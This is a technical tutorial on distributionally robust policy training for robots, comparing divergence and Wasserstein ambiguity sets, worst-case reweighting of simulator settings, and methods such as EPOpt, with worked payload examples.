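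To keep the problem tractable, Xu and colleagues let the adversary choose separately for each belief, which again yields a Bellman equation and a contraction. As in the per-step sets, the adversary's choices are therefore not coordinated over time, so it can favour low friction now and high friction later while the belief leaves friction uncertain. But it can distort the belief only within limits, so observations still matter. The training algorithms perturb the stored beliefs, and Xu and colleagues report that they were more robust to errors in the belief than standard robust methods in simulated control tasks and a football game.

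Grouping weakens the adversary at a given radius, because the adversary can then shift probability between groups but not within them. Suppose the boxes form three groups: light (1 and 2 kg), medium (3 kg) and heavy (4 and 5 kg). Within the heavy group, 4 kg boxes stay twice as common as 5 kg boxes, so A averages 50 there and B averages 68. Moving 0.2 from light to heavy lowers A's average by 10 to 73 and B's by 1.4 to 71.5, so A is now better. Without groups, the adversary could move the same 0.2 to 5 kg alone, and B led by 69.9 to 65. An engineer should use such groups only with good reason to think that the proportions inside them will hold, which they would not if, for example, a new customer shipped only 5 kg boxes.

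## Choosing how to measure the distance between parameter distributions

The radius limits how far the adversary can move the parameter distribution from the nominal one, and the choice of distance determines how that movement is measured. For a distribution over payloads, the distance can depend on how much probability moves, how rare the new payloads were under the nominal distribution, or how many kilograms separate them from the old ones. A warehouse's payload distribution can therefore lie well inside the ball defined by one distance and outside the ball defined by another.

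### Distances that compare probabilities

Many common distances compare $q(\xi)$ with $p_0(\xi)$ one setting at a time. For a finite list of settings they have the form

$$D_\phi(q\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_{\xi} p_0(\xi)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q(\xi)}{p_0(\xi)}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. Statisticians call this a $\phi$-divergence. Three choices of $\phi$ give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the chi-square divergence and total variation:

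$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_\xi q\ln\frac{q}{p_0},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_\xi \frac{(q-p_0)^2}{p_0},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_\xi |q-p_0|.$$

For continuous parameters, integrals over densities replace the sums.

Total variation depends only on how much probability moves. KL and chi-square also increase when it moves to settings that are rare under $p_0$, and chi-square increases much more steeply. Suppose the adversary adds 0.1 to the probability of one payload. If the payload's nominal probability was 0.1, it contributes 0.14 to the KL divergence and 0.10 to chi-square. If its nominal probability was 0.01, it contributes 0.26 to KL and 1.0 to chi-square. A designer who worries about settings that $p_0$ makes very rare should therefore prefer KL, and one who considers those settings an artefact of a wide $p_0$ should prefer chi-square.

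### A cap on each probability, and CVaR

An engineer may find it easier to say that no payload will turn up more than twice as often as estimated. This statement is a cap, $q(\xi)\le p_0(\xi)/\alpha$ for every setting, with $\alpha=0.5$. Against policy A, the adversary raises the 5 kg boxes to their cap of 0.2 and the 4 kg boxes to 0.4, then gives the remaining 0.4 to the 3 kg boxes. A's average under this distribution is 68, which is its CVaR at level 0.5, the average over the worst half of the nominal distribution. In symbols,

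$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{q\,\le\,p_0/\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[J(\pi,\xi)].$$

For $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the worst fraction includes all the 4 kg and 5 kg boxes and some of the 3 kg boxes, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A)=\frac{0.1\cdot10+0.2\cdot70+(\alpha-0.3)\cdot95}{\alpha}=95-\frac{13.5}{\alpha},$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(B)=\frac{0.1\cdot60+0.2\cdot72+(\alpha-0.3)\cdot75}{\alpha}=75-\frac{2.1}{\alpha}.$$

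A and B are equal at $\alpha=11.4/20=0.57$. At $\alpha=0.6$, A leads 72.5 to 71.5, and at $\alpha=0.5$, B leads 70.8 to 68. The choice therefore depends on whether any payload could be more than about 1.75 times as common as estimated.

At the crossing, 5 kg boxes make up 17.5% of the load, whereas with total variation the choice changed only at 23.5%. The share is lower here because the cap stops the adversary from shifting all the probability to 5 kg boxes, so the adversary also raises the share of 4 kg boxes to 35%, which hurts A as well. This shift has a total variation distance of 0.30, more than twice the 0.135 that was enough when all of it went to 5 kg boxes.

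The CVaR here averages the expected returns of the worst parameter settings. Averaging the returns of the worst individual episodes instead would also count episodes that went badly because of sensor noise or an awkward starting position. The resulting CVaR would be lower or equal, and the policy would be partly guarding against ordinary randomness that the nominal model already describes.

A cap also limits the other divergences. If no probability rises by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, then the KL divergence is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$, chi-square is at most $1/\alpha-1$ and total variation is at most $1-\alpha$. So a KL ball of radius $\ln 2\approx0.69$ contains every distribution that at most doubles each probability, but it also contains some that raise the probability of a rare setting by much more. Total variation is related exactly to CVaR, a result Kuhn and colleagues attribute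 to Jiang and Guan and to Shapiro. If the adversary may use only settings whose nominal probability is above zero, the worst average return over a total variation ball of radius $t$ is $(1-t)$ times CVaR at level $1-t$, plus $t$ times the lowest return. With $t=0.1$, A averages 81.1 over its worst 90% and has a lowest return of 10, so its worst average is $0.9\cdot81.1+0.1\cdot10\approx74$.

### Distance in kilograms

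None of these distances takes account of the fact that 5 kg is closer to 4 kg than to 2 kg. The Wasserstein distance does, because it treats $p_0$ as a pile of sand and charges for carrying the sand to its new place:

$$W_p(q,p_0)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\xi')\sim\gamma}\big[d(\xi,\xi')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The transport plan $\gamma$ is a joint distribution over old settings $\xi$ and new settings $\xi'$ that turns $p_0$ into $q$. The designer chooses the ground distance $d$ between two settings and the exponent $p\ge1$. If $p=1$ and the only parameter is measured in kilograms, $W_1$ is the average distance, in kilograms, that the probability must move. The table compares three ways of moving a probability of 0.1.

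| Move | KL | Chi-square | Total variation | Largest ratio $q/p_0$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 kg to 5 kg | 0.069 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 kg |
| From 2 kg to 5 kg | 0.069 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 kg |
| From 5 kg to 6 kg | infinite | infinite | 0.1 | infinite | 0.1 kg |

Every distance except Wasserstein assigns the same value to the first two moves. If boxes become heavier because packers add a little to each one, the first move is much more likely than the second, and $W_1$ reflects this by assigning it a smaller distance. If a new customer arrives with a different product, the old weights are irrelevant, and there is no reason for the distance to depend on how many kilograms the weight changed.

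A larger exponent gives long moves more weight relative to short ones. In the limit $p=\infty$, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, only the longest move counts, regardless of how much probability moves that far. A $W_\infty$ ball of radius 1 kg lets every box be up to 1 kg lighter or heavier than recorded, which suits data from an inaccurate scale. If 6 kg boxes exist, and A earns 0 with them and B earns 40, the worst averages in this ball are 59 for A and 67.3 for B.

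Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, argue for Wasserstein distance with an example about patients. They construct two distributions of a risk index, both with a KL divergence of 0.21 from the nominal one. One has fewer high-risk patients than the nominal distribution, which the other resembles. With squared distance as the transport cost, their Wasserstein distances are 2.07 and 1.42, respectively. Wasserstein distance therefore distinguishes the two, but it places the easier population farther away, and an adversary would never choose that population. The example shows that KL ignores how far probability mass moves, but whether this matters depends on which harmful shifts are plausible.

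### Settings with no nominal probability

If the nominal distribution gives a 6 kg box zero probability, so does every distribution in a KL ball of finite radius, because a probability $q > 0$ would add a term $q\ln(q/0)$ and make the divergence infinite. The same restriction applies to chi-square and the cap. B's average return under any distribution in these balls therefore cannot fall below 60, its return at 5 kg, although its return at 6 kg would be only 40.

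A $W_1$ ball of radius 0.1 kg already contains the distribution in which 6 kg boxes replace all the 5 kg boxes. This lowers B's average from 72.9 to 70.9, the lowest value in that ball. At a radius of 3 kg, the adversary can replace the whole load with 6 kg boxes, and B's worst average is 40.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, a $\phi$-divergence ball confines the adversary to the nominal settings if $\phi(s)$ grows faster than linearly in $s$, as it does for KL and chi-square. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) includes this growth condition in its definition but notes that more general divergence sets can do without it. For total variation, $\phi$ grows only linearly, so the adversary can reach new settings unless the designer forbids it, as much of the literature does. The common claim that divergence balls as a class exclude new settings, which Wen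 and Yang (2026) make in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, is therefore too broad.

With 6 kg boxes allowed, the total variation adversary shifts all the probability it moves to 6 kg. Up to $t=0.3$, the worst averages are $83-100t$ for A and $72.9-35t$ for B, and they cross at $t=0.155$ instead of $0.135$. But moving the same probability to a 60 kg box would produce no larger a total variation distance, so the result depends heavily on the list of possible payloads.

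Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence also changes which distributions the ball can contain. Giving 10% to the 6 kg box and shrinking all the other probabilities in proportion yields a divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|q)$ of only $\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.105$, but removing a nominal payload entirely now makes the divergence infinite. Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting ball a likelihood ambiguity set because, when $p_0$ consists of observed proportions over a finite list, it contains the distributions that make the observations sufficiently likely. This helps an engineer who weighed ten boxes and found none of 5 kg. A distribution with 10% of 5 kg boxes and the rest in the observed proportions makes that sample $0.9^{10}\approx35\%$ as likely as the best fit does, so a moderately sized ball contains it.

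A very narrow $p_0$ causes almost the same trouble as a zero probability. The DROPO and DROID fits to the real box have means 40 mm apart and standard deviations below 0.1 mm. If both are normal distributions, the KL divergence is at least the squared difference in means divided by twice the nominal variance, which is more than 80,000 here. $W_2$ between two normal distributions in one dimension is $\sqrt{(\mu-\mu')^2+(\sigma-\sigma')^2}$, or about 40 mm for these fits. An engineer can judge whether a radius of 40 mm is reasonable much more easily than a KL radius of 80,000.

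### Scales and limits for a Wasserstein ball

KL, chi-square and total variation have the same value whether the simulator records mass in kilograms or grams, because a change of units does not alter the probabilities. A Wasserstein distance over several parameters does change, so the designer has to decide how a kilogram compares with a unit of friction. For mass $m$ and friction coefficient $\mu$, one possible ground distance is

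$$d(\xi,\xi')=\sqrt{\left(\frac{m-m'}{s_m}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\mu-\mu'}{s_\mu}\right)^2}.$$

Without the scales $s_m$ and $s_\mu$, halving the friction from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as the same distance as adding 0.4 kg to the box. If the simulator uses grams, it counts the same as adding 0.4 g, and the adversary uses nearly all of its allowed distance to change the friction. A reasonable choice is to set the scales to errors that the engineer finds equally believable. With $s_m=0.5$ kg and $s_\mu=0.05$, adding 1 kg is a distance of 2 and halving the friction is a distance of 8. For a parameter known only to within a factor, such as joint damping, it makes more sense to measure differences in its logarithm, so that doubling and halving are equal distances.

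The ball also needs limits. An adversary that can move a setting anywhere will choose negative friction or a payload above the rated load if that hurts the policy enough. Limiting each parameter to a range prevents this but still allows impossible combinations. For example, none of a rigid body's three principal moments of inertia can exceed the sum of the other two, but an adversary that shifts each moment separately can break this rule. It is safer to let the adversary change the size and density of the box and have the simulator calculate mass and inertia from them. A KL ball avoids the problem if $p_0$ contains only possible combinations, since the adversary reweights complete settings. If $p_0$ instead draws every parameter independently from its own range, it already includes impossible combinations, and the adversary can make them more common.

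Even sensible limits may leave the ball too large. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) warns that a Wasserstein ball alone may lead to excessively costly solutions, and mentions several works that add constraints on moments such as the mean. Wen and Yang similarly object that the approximations that make Wasserstein problems easier to solve can admit many distributions inconsistent with the nominal one.

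Another option is to let the adversary alter the parameters of a generative model, such as a diffusion model, while the model's reconstruction loss on nominal data stays below a limit. This loss, plus terms that do not depend on the altered parameters, provably bounds $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|q)$, so the model can generate new settings. The method has been tested on series prediction and image classification. To learn which simulator parameter values occur together, the model would need measurements from many robots, which few engineers have.

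### Balls defined by means and covariances

Sometimes the engineer has a reliable mean and covariance for the parameters but no trustworthy shape for the distribution. Delage and Ye proposed an ambiguity set for this case in 2010. Given an estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, it contains every distribution $q$ on the permitted settings that satisfies

$$(\mathbb{E}_q[\xi]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_q[\xi]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_q\big[(\xi-\hat\mu)(\xi-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

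The first condition keeps the mean inside an ellipsoid around $\hat\mu$. The second limits the spread in every direction, where $A\preceq B$ means that $B-A$ has no negative eigenvalues. The numbers $\gamma_1\ge0$ and $\gamma_2\ge1$ replace the radius. Dividing by $\hat\Sigma$ also removes the parameters' units, because it expresses every parameter relative to its estimated spread.

The estimated payload distribution has a mean of 3 kg and a variance of 1.2 kg². Even the smallest moment set, with $\gamma_1=0$ and $\gamma_2=1$, contains many other distributions. In one, 40% of boxes weigh 2 kg, 40% weigh 3 kg and 20% weigh 5 kg, so the 5 kg boxes are twice as common as estimated and there are no 4 kg boxes. This distribution is the worst in the set for A, with an average of 80. A moment set can also include parameter values absent from the estimate, such as the 6 kg boxes in a distribution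 where 30% of boxes weigh 2 kg, 60% weigh 3 kg and 10% weigh 6 kg.

Its main attraction is a statistical guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues report that, with the mean and covariance of independent samples, one can choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. The theorem as stated in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) also requires the parameters to stay within a known bounded region around their true mean. The samples must be measurements of the parameters themselves from different robots or boxes, such as the measured weight of each box, so a covariance fitted to one robot's trajectories does not qualify.

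### When the worst average is infinite

The worst average return can also be minus infinity. This easily happens in linear quadratic control, where the next state depends linearly on the current state and the command, and the cost is quadratic. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) trains one controller on a distribution of such systems. The paper allows only controllers that stabilize every system in the distribution, because the average cost may otherwise be unbounded or undefined.

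For example, let the state follow $x_{t+1}=a x_t+u_t$ with the controller $u_t=-x_t$, so that every step multiplies the state by $a-1$. Starting from $x_0=1$, the sum of all squared states is

$$L(a)=\frac{1}{1-(a-1)^2}\quad\text{if } |a-1|<1,$$

and infinite otherwise. Suppose $p_0$ is uniform between 1.2 and 1.8. The cost is then at most 2.78 at any nominal setting, and no amount of reweighting can push the average above that. A $W_1$ ball, however small, lets the adversary move a tiny probability to $a=2$, where the state never decays, and the worst average cost is infinite. Forbidding values above 1.9 brings it down to at most 5.26, and so does a $W_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1.

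If the parameters have no upper limit, the worst case in a $W_p$ ball also depends on how fast the loss grows. Moving a probability of $\varepsilon/d$ over a distance $d$ uses a $W_1$ radius of $\varepsilon$. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, this move raises the average loss by roughly $\varepsilon d$, which grows without limit as $d$ increases. For the worst case to be finite, the loss must therefore grow no faster than the distance to the power $p$.

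A KL ball can also have an infinite worst case, even when the controller stabilizes every nominal system. Suppose $a$ lies between 1 and 2 with density $2(2-a)$, so values close to 2 are rare. The average loss is $2\ln2\approx1.39$, but the worst average is infinite for every positive KL radius, because a KL adversary can multiply very small probabilities by very large factors while adding little divergence. The worst average over a KL ball is finite only if $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{sL}]$ is finite for some $s>0$ (a finite exponential moment), and here the loss grows too quickly near 2 for any such $s$ to exist. Chi-square requires only a finite variance, but this example fails that condition as well. The cap keeps the worst average finite whenever the nominal average is finite and the loss is never negative. No probability can rise by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the worst average here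 is at most $1.39/\alpha$.

Bounded episode returns remove the problem for all these balls. If an episode has $T$ steps and every reward is at least $-R$, the return is at least $-TR$ in every setting, and so is any average over settings. Shen and colleagues use the same kind of bound to show that the Wasserstein problem has a finite solution when the loss is bounded. In practice, the designer should not only limit the number of steps but also clip the penalty at each step or end the episode when the robot falls, because a finite cost can still be very large. In the linear example with $a=2.5$, the cost over 200 steps is about $10^{70}$.

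The size of the bound still matters. If a fall subtracts a million points, an adversary that raises the probability of a fall by 0.001 lowers the average by about a thousand points, and the objective then measures little except the frequency of falls.

| Distance | Settings within reach | Required inputs and conditions | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)$ | Nominal ones only | Wide enough $p_0$; finite exponential moment of the loss | An ensemble of simulators that covers the plausible physics |
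| Chi-square | Nominal ones only | Wide enough $p_0$; finite variance of the loss | As for KL, with less weight on very rare settings |
| Total variation | Any permitted setting, unless restricted | A list of permitted settings; bounded loss | A small share of units with arbitrary faults |
| Cap $q\le p_0/\alpha$ (CVaR) | Nominal ones only | Largest believable increase in any probability; finite average loss | Doubts about how common known conditions are |
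| Wasserstein | Any permitted setting, at a cost that grows with distance | Scales, exponent and joint limits; limited growth of the loss | Measurement errors, or a narrow $p_0$ |
| Delage–Ye moments | Any permitted setting | Mean and covariance from direct measurements; at most quadratic loss | A measured fleet whose distribution has an unknown shape |

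## Training against a divergence ball by reweighting simulator settings

If the settings form a finite list, the adversary in a divergence ball only has to choose one weight per setting. For KL and chi-square divergences, a formula gives these weights from the simulated returns. Training is then domain randomization with weights that change after every policy update.

### The worst weights under KL

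Let $J_k$ be the current policy's return at setting $\xi_k$ and $p_k$ the nominal probability of that setting. The adversary minimizes $\sum_k q_kJ_k$ subject to $\sum_k q_k\ln(q_k/p_k)\le\rho$ and $\sum_k q_k=1$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the first constraint and $\nu$ for the second, the derivative with respect to $q_k$ vanishes when

$$J_k+\lambda\Big(\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}+1\Big)+\nu=0.$$

Solving for $q_k$ and writing $\beta=1/\lambda$ gives

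$$q_k=\frac{p_k\,e^{-\beta J_k}}{Z(\beta)},\qquad Z(\beta)=\sum_j p_j\,e^{-\beta J_j}.$$

At $\beta=0$ these are the nominal probabilities, and a larger $\beta$ moves more probability to settings with low returns. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to $\beta$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_q(J)$, which is never negative for $\beta\ge 0$, so bisection can find the $\beta$ at which the divergence equals $\rho$. For policy A and $\rho=0.05$, $\beta=0.02$ gives a divergence of 0.253 and $\beta=0.01$ gives 0.049. A few more halvings of the interval give $\beta\approx0.01006$. In the resulting worst load, boxes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg make up 8.1%, 16.1%, 34.0%, 21.8% and 20.0% of the total, respectively, and A's average return is 73.8.

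The same value comes from a maximization over a single number, the dual problem:

$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)\le\rho}\ \sum_k q_kJ_k\;=\;\max_{\beta>0}\Big[-\frac1\beta\ln Z(\beta)-\frac{\rho}{\beta}\Big].$$

For A, the two terms are about 78.7 and 5.0. Every positive $\beta$ gives a valid lower bound on the worst average, and the expression is flat near its maximum. A $\beta$ that is 25% too large lowers the bound by only 0.3 points, so the bisection can stop early.

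| KL radius $\rho$ | Worst average of A | Share of 5 kg boxes in A's worst load | Worst average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0 | 10% | 72.9 |
| 0.05 | 73.8 | 20% | 71.3 |
| 0.083 | 70.8 | 23% | 70.8 |
| 0.25 | 60.6 | 35% | 69.1 |
| 2.30 | 10.0 | 100% | 60.0 |

The ranking changes at a radius of about 0.083. The share of 5 kg boxes at that radius is almost the same as the 23.5% at which the ranking changed with total variation.

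The last radius is $\ln 10$, the divergence of the point mass at 5 kg, and a larger radius has no further effect. For a finite list of simulators, the divergence is bounded. With 16 equally likely simulators, it cannot exceed $\ln16\approx2.77$, so the bisection needs a rule that puts all the weight on the worst simulator when the radius is larger. Kim and Sreenath state that the divergence grows without bound as $\beta$ increases, so that some $\beta$ matches any radius, but this is wrong for a finite list.

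A designer could also skip the bisection and fix $\beta$, which penalizes the adversary for divergence instead of limiting it. But $\beta$ has units of one over the return. If all rewards are multiplied by ten and $\beta$ stays at 0.01, the share of 5 kg boxes in A's worst load rises from about 20% to 99%. The same happens more gradually when returns grow as the policy learns. A fixed $\rho$ avoids this because the bisection rescales $\beta$ each time.

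### The worst weights under chi-square

Write each weight as $q_k=p_k(1+h_k)$. The $h_k$ must average zero under $p_0$, and the chi-square divergence is their variance, $\sum_k p_kh_k^2$. The adversary changes the average return by the covariance between $h$ and $J$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this covariance is at least $-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(J)}$. Therefore

$$\min_{q:\,\chi^2(q,p_0)\le\rho}\ \sum_k q_kJ_k=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[J]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(J)},$$

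$$q_k=p_k\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(J)}}\,\big(J_k-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[J]\big)\right),$$

as long as no weight is negative. The variance here is between settings, so chance within an episode does not count.

The variance is 711 for A and 19.89 for B, so their worst averages are $83-26.66\sqrt\rho$ and $72.9-4.46\sqrt\rho$. Both equal 70.9 at $\rho\approx0.207$, where 5 kg boxes make up 22.5% of A's worst load. For small shifts, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence, so a radius of 0.2 allows a smaller shift under chi-square than under KL.

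As $\rho$ increases, the setting with the highest return is the first whose probability reaches zero. This happens at $\rho=711/17^2\approx2.46$ for A and at about 4.5 for B. For larger $\rho$, the adversary has to leave some weights at zero and solve again for the others, and the simple formula underestimates the worst average. At $\rho=9$, for example, the ball contains the point mass at 5 kg and A's true worst average is 10, but the formula gives 3.

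Training directly on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation can reward a policy for performing worse. With $\rho=3$, the formula gives 1 kg and 2 kg boxes a weight of about $-0.1$ times their nominal probability. The objective then increases when the policy handles these boxes slightly worse, because the standard deviation penalty shrinks by more than the mean falls.

### From weights to a policy update

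The worst weights depend on the policy, so it may seem that the gradient has to account for how they change. It does not. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters. Differentiating the dual expression with $\beta$ held fixed gives

$$\nabla_\theta\Big[-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_k p_k\,e^{-\beta J_k(\theta)}\Big]=\sum_k q_k\,\nabla_\theta J_k(\theta).$$

The optimal $\beta$ also shifts with $\theta$, but because it maximizes the dual, a small shift has no first-order effect on the dual's value. The same result, known as Danskin's theorem, holds for any of these balls when the worst distribution is unique. The learner can therefore compute the worst weights, treat them as constants, and take an ordinary policy-gradient step on the weighted average.

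One iteration of training goes as follows.

1. Draw $K$ settings from $p_0$ and give each a starting weight of $1/K$. With a short list such as the five payloads, use the whole list and its nominal probabilities.
2. Run several episodes at each setting with the current policy and average their returns to estimate $J_k$.
3. Subtract the lowest estimate from all of them, which leaves the weights unchanged but prevents numerical underflow. Then bisect on $\beta$ until the KL divergence equals $\rho$.
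4. Multiply each episode's term in the policy loss by $q_k$ divided by the starting weight, and take one small step with a standard policy-gradient method.
5. Discard the weights and start again with the new policy.

Step 4 reuses the episodes from step 2, so each iteration needs no more simulation than domain randomization with the same batch size. However, the weighted average of $N$ equally noisy episodes is only about as precise as an unweighted average of $N/(1+\chi^2)$ episodes, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence of the weights from $p_0$. For policy A, this is 89% of the episodes at a KL radius of 0.05 and 58% at 0.25. If the estimate becomes too imprecise, the designer can draw new episodes from $q$ and update on those without weights, which takes more simulation.

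Step 4 has to be small because the weights are worst-case only for the current policy. If the learner optimized fully against one set of weights, training could swing between heavy and light boxes. Kim and Sreenath smooth their simulators' scores with moving averages, which damps the swings but makes the adversary slower to respond to a new weakness.

### Small batches make the adversary too weak

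When settings are sampled, the adversary can reweight only the settings in the batch. Suppose the objective is CVaR at level 0.1, and the learner estimates it from the worst tenth of a batch. For policy A, the true value is 10, which is the return with 5 kg boxes. In a batch of ten, the estimate is the lowest return, and about 35% of such batches contain no 5 kg box.

| Boxes in the batch | Average estimate of A's CVaR at level 0.1 |
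|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 17.1 |
| 240 | 14.6 |
| All (exact value) | 10.0 |

Averaging over many batches does not remove this error, because the error depends on the size of each batch, not the number of batches. Here it shrinks only in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size.

KL has the same problem. Kim and Sreenath point out that the dual contains the logarithm of an average, so by Jensen's inequality its sample version is too high on average. This bias can reverse a ranking. At $\rho=0.25$, batches of two boxes give an average estimate of 75.1 for A and 71.7 for B, although the exact worst averages are 60.6 and 69.1. Noise in the returns biases the estimate downward, because the adversary then puts more weight on settings whose returns were low by chance.

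The simplest way to avoid this error is to run all five payloads in every iteration instead of sampling them. With continuous parameters, the learner can keep return estimates for several hundred settings and refresh some of them at each iteration. The adversary then has a large batch to reweight, although some of the estimates are out of date. The learner can also sample hard settings more often than they occur under $p_0$ and reduce their starting weights in proportion. For example, if half of all simulated boxes weigh 5 kg, a batch of ten almost always includes at least one.

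Another remedy uses a threshold that carries over from one batch to the next. CVaR has the equivalent form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_y\Big\{y-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\max(y-J,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $y$ this is a plain average, which a batch of any size estimates without bias. Take policy A, $\alpha=0.1$ and $y=70$. A batch of ten without a 5 kg box gives an estimate of 70, a batch with one gives 10, and a batch with two gives $-50$. The estimates vary a lot, but they average exactly 10. The learner adjusts $y$ slowly by gradient steps alongside the policy. For KL, the corresponding form is

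$$\max_{\beta>0,\;\mu}\Big\{\mu+\frac{1-\rho}{\beta}-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\beta(\mu-J)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The factor $e^{\beta(\mu-J_k)}$ now replaces $q_k/p_k$, and the slowly changing $\mu$ replaces the normalization within each batch. The estimate is unbiased for given $\beta$ and $\mu$ if the returns are accurate.

Kim and Sreenath suggest subtracting a safety margin of roughly $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}\,/\beta$, where $m$ is the number of samples and $\delta$ the accepted probability of error. For A at $\rho=0.05$, with 100 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 17 points. The adversary lowers A's average by only 9 points, so the margin is too crude to help choose between policies. It also does not affect training, because it leaves the gradient for a given $\beta$ unchanged.

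### Training on the worst tenth

An early and still common version of this approach uses a CVaR objective with neural-network policies. In each iteration, *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) draws 240 simulators from the nominal distribution and runs one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each. It then passes only the fraction $\alpha$ of episodes with the lowest returns to TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. With $\alpha=0.1$, the update uses 24 of the 240 episodes.

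EPOpt ranks single episodes, not the average return at each setting, so its gradient, unlike the one above, must account for how a change in the policy changes which episodes fall into the worst tenth. The correct gradient scores each selected episode by how far its return lies below the cutoff. If the learner used raw, positive returns instead, it would make the selected bad episodes more likely. EPOpt deals with this by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return fitted only to the selected episodes. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiments, performance fell quickly without the baseline.

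Training on the worst tenth from the start was also unstable. An untrained robot falls in nearly every simulator, and its worst episodes contain little worth imitating. The researchers therefore trained on all episodes for the first 100 iterations and lowered $\alpha$ for the next 100.

Their main test was Hopper, with variable torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They evaluated each policy on a grid of parameter values, and the percentiles below are taken over that grid.

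| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| $\alpha=1$ (domain randomization) | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| $\alpha=0.05$ | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

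Going from $\alpha=1$ to $\alpha=0.1$ more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by 5%, which is a good tradeoff. Randomization had already achieved most of the improvement in the mean over a single simulator. But at $\alpha=0.5$ the low percentiles were worse than with no adversary, and at $\alpha=0.05$, where each update used only 12 episodes, the 10th percentile was lower than at $\alpha=0.1$. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

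In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues held the torso mass fixed during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. They also updated the nominal distribution with data from a simulated target robot. Starting from a distribution far from the robot's true parameters, EPOpt produced a good policy after 11 episodes on the target. Lowering $\alpha$ cannot replace this update when $p_0$ leaves out the robot's true setting.

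EPOpt's critics object that it throws away all the good episodes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, argue that this sacrifices average performance, and derive a bound meant to improve the average and the worst case together. If $\xi_w$ is the worst setting for the current policy, then after an update to $\pi'$

$$J(\pi',\xi_w)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[J(\pi',\xi)]-\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[\Delta(\xi_w,\xi)]-C,$$

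where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the two simulators' next states, taken at the time step where its average is largest, and $C$ grows with the change in the policy. A high average return therefore guarantees a decent worst case, provided that the training settings behave much like the worst one.

The guarantee is very weak in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor multiplying the expectation is $19{,}800\,r_{\max}$, but two discounted returns can differ by at most $200\,r_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the average distance is below about 0.01. In a deterministic simulator, the distance between two settings is 1 whenever they lead to even slightly different next states.

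Jiang and colleagues accordingly replace the penalty with one that they can tune. Their practical algorithm draws settings uniformly, estimates the return at each from several episodes, and finds the worst one. It then computes the score

$$\hat E(\xi)=\hat J(\pi,\xi)-\kappa\,\|\xi-\xi_w\|$$

and keeps every setting that scores at least as high as the worst, whose own penalty is zero. The learner updates the policy on the episodes from these settings with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method. At $\kappa=0$ it keeps all settings, as domain randomization does, and with a large enough $\kappa$ it keeps only the worst.

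For policy A and $\kappa=40$ per kilogram, the rule keeps the 3, 4 and 5 kg boxes. It drops the 2 kg boxes because they are three kilograms from the worst setting and their return is only 90 points higher. For policy B, whose returns differ much less, the rule keeps only the 5 kg boxes at the same $\kappa$, so training becomes minimax. The size of the adversary changes with the scale of the returns, as it does with a fixed $\beta$ under KL. Within the selected group, the method ignores both the nominal probabilities and the size of the shortfall.

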